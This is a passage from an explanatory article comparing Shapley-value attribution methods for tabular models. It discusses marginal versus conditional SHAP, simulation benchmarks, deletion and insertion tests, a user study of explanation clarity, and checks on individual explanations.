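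With dependent features, the original difficulty returns. The certainty test covers every combination of values, including impossible ones, so the output for a single impossible combination can change the attributions. In the children example, changing the output for the impossible person to −5 moves target A's attributions from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). Checking only possible people prevents this, but then the feature that the model never uses receives half of the credit for target B, because having no children guarantees an output of 0, just as having no child at school does.

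## How can one tell which variant gives the better explanation?

A bank can check a predicted default against what the borrower later did. It can't check an attribution that way, because it has no record of how much of the prediction was due to income. Researchers often simulate data instead, because a known distribution lets them calculate exact attributions and measure how close each method comes. But they first have to decide which attributions count as correct, and supporters of marginal and conditional SHAP disagree about that.

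### Two answer keys

In their main simulation, Taufiq and colleagues take the marginal attributions as the truth. The model ignores feature 2, which has a correlation of 0.85 with feature 1, so conditional SHAP counts as wrong whenever it ranks feature 2 first. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (Olsen, Glad and colleagues, 2023) instead takes the conditional attributions as the truth, and treats marginal SHAP as a simple way to estimate them that becomes biased when features depend on each other.

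The table applies both keys to the target (2, 2) in Taufiq and colleagues' example, with a plausible region that holds 99% of the data. The error is the average absolute difference from the key.

| Method | Attributions | Error if marginal SHAP is the truth | Error if conditional SHAP is the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.85 |
| ManifoldShap | (1.44, 0.56) | 0.56 | 0.29 |
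| Conditional SHAP | (1.15, 0.85) | 0.85 | 0 |

ManifoldShap ranks second whichever of the two sets of attributions is treated as correct. It did best in Taufiq and colleagues' tests with altered models, but those tests treated the original model's marginal attributions as correct.

Studies of linear models conflict in the same way. Janzing and colleagues treated the values from the marginal formula as correct and found marginal SHAP more accurate than conditional SHAP. Olsen and colleagues treated the conditional values as correct and found that, for plain linear models, marginal SHAP was among the least accurate methods once the features were correlated.

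Mase and colleagues doubt that a "bakeoff" between methods could settle which definition is right. Running the model shows what a change to an input does to the output, but the question of why the output came out as it did may have several good answers. They compare this to a candidate who loses an election by 10,000 votes when each of ten issues lost her more than that. Blaming any one of them seems as reasonable as blaming another. Their own comparison of methods also depends on a choice of definition, because they count the ability to credit features the model doesn't use as an advantage.

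The conditional average minimises Frye and colleagues' held-out score, so using this score to compare variants means assuming that conditional SHAP is the goal. The score is therefore not neutral, even though it can be computed without knowing the true attributions.

### Accuracy once the definition is fixed

These tests are more useful for comparing ways of estimating the same quantity. Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normally distributed features at four levels of correlation. They used 1,000 rows to fit models ranging from plain linear regression to nonlinear models with interactions, and explained 250 predictions from each.

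Methods that assumed a normal distribution, or something close to it, were usually the most accurate when the features were correlated. The data fit that assumption, but an analyst with real data could not know this. When the data followed a skewed distribution instead, the normal method was no longer the most accurate, and a neural network that generates the absent values usually came second to the method that assumed the correct distribution. Marginal SHAP was accurate for independent features but often the least accurate for strongly correlated ones. It did relatively better with only 100 training rows, probably because the other methods had too little data to learn how the features depend on each other.

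They also tested the empirical method, which gives more weight to donors that resemble the target on the known features. It was in the middle of the field in most simulations. On real data with only numerical features, it had these held-out errors:

| Data set | Marginal SHAP | Empirical method | Best method in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone | 8.679 | 1.540 | 1.169 |
| Diabetes | 0.196 | 0.143 | 0.126 |
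| Wine | 0.145 | 0.088 | 0.071 |

Simple distance weights thus achieved 75% to 95% of the best method's improvement over marginal SHAP. The 2026 comparison that added TabPFN, *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, used the same data sets and measures of error, so it too shows which method best estimates conditional SHAP but not whether conditional SHAP is the right choice.

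Olsen and colleagues point out two limits of the held-out score. The lowest achievable score is usually unknown, so the score ranks methods without showing how close any of them is to the truth. It also measures errors in v(S) rather than in the attributions, where those errors can cancel. For example, if there are two features and v({1}) and v({2}) are both too high by 1, each attribution gains 0.5 from the ordering in which its feature comes first and loses 0.5 from the other ordering, so both attributions are still correct. In the simulations, however, methods with low held-out errors tended to have accurate attributions.

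A method that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about individual predictions. Olsen (2023), in *Precision of Individual Shapley Value Explanations*, examined the 250 explanations from one of the nonlinear simulations separately. Every method had large errors on the same observations, those farthest from the centre of the training data. Assuming the correct distribution reduced these errors but did not remove them. The methods have few training rows in these outer regions from which to learn how features depend on each other.

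Scale explains part of the pattern, because the model includes terms such as x₁x₂² that grow quickly away from the centre. The attributions there are larger and can therefore have larger errors. Olsen notes that dividing by the prediction's distance from the average would not solve this, because that distance can be close to zero. In three explanations he shows in detail, most methods still identified the influential features. He therefore considers the attributions of unusual targets safer for roughly ranking features than for further calculations.

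### Deletion and insertion tests

One can also test an explanation on the model itself. A deletion test replaces the target's values with those of a reference input, one at a time, in the order that should lower the prediction fastest according to the attributions. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls quickly. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, adapted this test from image classification to numerical predictions. Their insertion test makes the same replacements in the order that should raise the prediction fastest. The score for either test is the area between the curve of predictions and a straight line from the first prediction to the last, and larger is better.

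These tests run the model on a hybrid at every step between the target and the reference, so they can give a method a higher score for relying on unrealistic inputs. For example, the altered children model outputs −5 for the impossible person. With A as the target and someone without children as the reference, marginal SHAP ranks "has children" first. Replacing that value creates the impossible person, and the output falls from 1 to −5, which is 5.5 below the straight line. Cohort Shapley ranks "has a child at school" first. Replacing that value gives a realistic person with an output of 0, only 0.5 below the line. The deletion test therefore gives marginal SHAP a score 11 times as high, entirely because of the model's output for a person who can't exist.

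Hama and colleagues tried to limit this problem by choosing references close to the target. Each reference was the row whose prediction differed most from the target's among the 20 nearest eligible rows. They used two data sets. One had 38 features of houses in Bangalore, most of them yes/no, and a neural network predicted the prices of 391 held-out houses. The other had 16 measurements of particle collisions at CERN, and the network predicted the combined mass of two particles for 2,000 held-out collisions. For the collisions, they also tried a random row and the average of all rows as references.

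Two methods in the table use the model's slopes, meaning how fast its output changes with each input. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes along a straight path between the reference and the target, while input × gradient uses only the slopes at the target. House scores are in tens of millions of rupees, and collision scores are in GeV, a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass.

| Method | Houses, deletion | Houses, insertion | Collisions, insertion, nearby reference | Collisions, insertion, average reference |
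|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.423 | 0.628 | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.422 | 0.572 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| LIME | 0.395 | 0.499 | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| Input × gradient | 0.185 | 0.206 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Random order | −0.023 | −0.020 | −0.4 | 4.2 |

Kernel SHAP had the best results overall, but it had the advantage of using the same reference as the test. For the collisions with a nearby reference, it also ran the model on all 65,536 hybrids of the two rows, so its attributions were already based on every input used to test them. Cohort Shapley has no such advantage, which helps explain its much lower score on the same collisions.

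The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison. LIME scored more than twice as high as input × gradient with nearby references, but only about half as high with the average reference. The average is unrealistic because it gives each particle a charge near zero, while real charges are +1 or −1. For Kernel SHAP, the correlation between deletion and insertion scores was 0.82 with nearby references and −0.28 with random ones. Hama and colleagues also tested one ranking of the pixels in a photograph of an albatross, measuring the full area under the curve of the classifier's confidence. The deletion score, where smaller is better, was 0.27 when they replaced pixels with black and 0.98 when they replaced them with a blurred version.

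With random references, one pair of collisions had an insertion score of over 150 GeV, although all the masses in the data lie between 2 and 110 GeV. Hama and colleagues traced this to the model's extreme response to artificial inputs between the two rows. Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients both identified the features responsible. That helps with debugging the model, but under this test it also counts as an excellent explanation of an ordinary collision.

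Even exact Shapley values don't always produce the best order. Suppose that features 1, 2 and 3 raise a prediction by 3, 2 and 1, but changing both 1 and 2 reduces their combined effect by 1.5. The Shapley values are 2.25, 1.25 and 1. Changing the features in that order raises the prediction by a total of 3, then 3.5, then 4.5. Changing feature 3 before feature 2 gives totals of 3, 4 and 4.5, and so a larger area under the curve. Hama and colleagues prove that the Shapley order is optimal for models such as logistic regression, which apply an increasing function to a sum of separate effects.

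Retraining the model after removing features avoids testing it on inputs unlike its training data. Hama and colleagues replaced the highest-ranked features with averages or most common values, retrained the network and measured its error. For both Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients, the error grew almost linearly as they removed more features, so removing the supposedly important ones first added little extra error. Perhaps neither method found the important features, or the remaining features could replace the missing ones. However, this test measures how much features matter for accuracy, and a feature can strongly affect one prediction without being important for accuracy.

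### Asking the people who use the explanations

In 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether such scores predict which explanations help people. Their 37 participants, including five professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from data on maternal health, income, two kinds of credit and real card payments. Participants saw a model's risk score, either alone or with a bar chart of attributions and short written reasons. They decided whether the case was a risk and rated their confidence. They also rated each explanation as clear or confusing, without knowing which of eight Shapley variants had produced it.

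The results below are odds ratios. The clarity column compares each variant with the average explanation, and the other two columns compare it with no explanation. If half of all explanations were rated clear, an odds ratio of 1.52 would mean that about 60% of that variant's explanations were rated clear.

| How the variant fills in absent features | Clarity | Confidence | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
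| Draws each one independently | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| Uses altered inputs with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Conditional SHAP | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Marginal SHAP | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Uses the average | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Draws evenly from a fixed range | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Uses rows whose predictions fall in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |
| Uses zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |

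Participants gave the best clarity ratings to the variant that treats all absent features as independent, which also breaks the most dependencies between features. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues suggest that explanations of the model alone may be easier to follow than ones that also reflect complex relationships in the data. However, the differences among this variant, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP could be due to chance, since the standard errors of their ratings are between 0.14 and 0.19.

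No variant reliably improved decisions, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. Conditional SHAP, the average reference and the altered inputs all made participants more confident without making them more accurate. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a risk that such explanations lead people to trust a model too much. The size of the error in the model's score affected decisions far more than the choice of explanation did.

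The usual technical scores did not predict clarity or confidence. The variant that uses zeros had the best deletion score but the worst clarity rating, and the variant with the best insertion score had the second-worst clarity rating.

A clarity rating measures how easy people found an explanation to read. The participants had no independent way to find out what the model had done, so their ratings can't show that the attributions are correct. If a model relies equally on two related features, a chart that gives all the credit to one of them may look clearer than an accurate chart.

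The study also needed explanations within milliseconds, so it used neural networks to estimate all the attributions. For conditional SHAP, the estimates matched a slower calculation on the most important feature only 63% of the time, compared with 82% for the variant rated clearest. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore reflect the quality of the estimates. The researchers left out ManifoldShap because it required too much computation, and the eight variants they tested also did not include cohort Shapley or Joint Baseline Shapley.

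### Checks for a single explanation

A user judging a single explanation can at least check whether it depends on doubtful inputs or very few rows. If the method uses hybrids, the user can measure the distance from each hybrid to its nearest real row. The user can then flag a hybrid as implausible if this distance is greater than it is for 99% of held-out real rows, and report the share of flagged hybrids in each coalition. A classifier trained to recognise artificial rows can also flag implausible hybrids, though both methods give only an approximate boundary.

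The share alone doesn't show how much the flagged hybrids matter, since a single extreme output can dominate an attribution. The user can therefore calculate a range for each feature's attribution. The upper end comes from replacing the outputs for flagged hybrids with the highest reasonable output in coalitions that include the feature, and with the lowest in coalitions that don't. Doing the opposite gives the lower end.

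For target A in the children example, if the model's output for the impossible person can be anything from 0 to 1, the marginal SHAP value is between 0.325 and 0.55 for "has a child at school" and between 0 and 0.225 for "has children". The first feature therefore ranks higher for any output in that range. If the output could be as low as −5, the first feature's value could be anywhere from −0.80 to 0.55, and marginal SHAP would not show even the direction of its effect.

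For cohort Shapley, the equivalent check is to record how many rows remain after each feature is revealed. In the earlier example of an outlier on an irrelevant feature, all of that feature's credit came from steps that left only the target, while all of the relevant feature's credit came from a step that left about 24 other rows. Separating the credit by the number of remaining rows exposes the error, which the bootstrap did not reveal.

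Methods that weight donors by distance need a different count, because every donor has some weight. A common measure is the effective number of donors:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

Ten equal weights give 10, but if one donor has nearly all the weight, the result is close to 1. For ManifoldShap, the user can count the hybrids left in each coalition after filtering.

Marginal and conditional SHAP both assign zero to a column of random numbers that is unrelated to the other features and that the model never receives. A user can add such a column as a test. If an estimate of either one gives the column any credit, the estimate is wrong. The column should include a few rare, extreme values, since Zhao and colleagues found that these caused the largest errors.

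The user can repeat the calculation with other bins, bandwidths or thresholds, ideally chosen before seeing any results. The attributions should change somewhat, because a wider bandwidth or a lower density threshold brings a method closer to marginal SHAP. A gradual shift towards the marginal SHAP values may reflect the difference between the two methods' definitions, while sudden jumps or repeated changes of sign suggest that a few rows or hybrids are causing them.

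Attributions can also be stable and wrong. For the flat with three unique values, every similarity rule narrow enough to exclude the other flats gives the same equal shares. The result would look reliable to someone who tried several such rules, but they could see from the cohort sizes that the flat had been compared only with itself.
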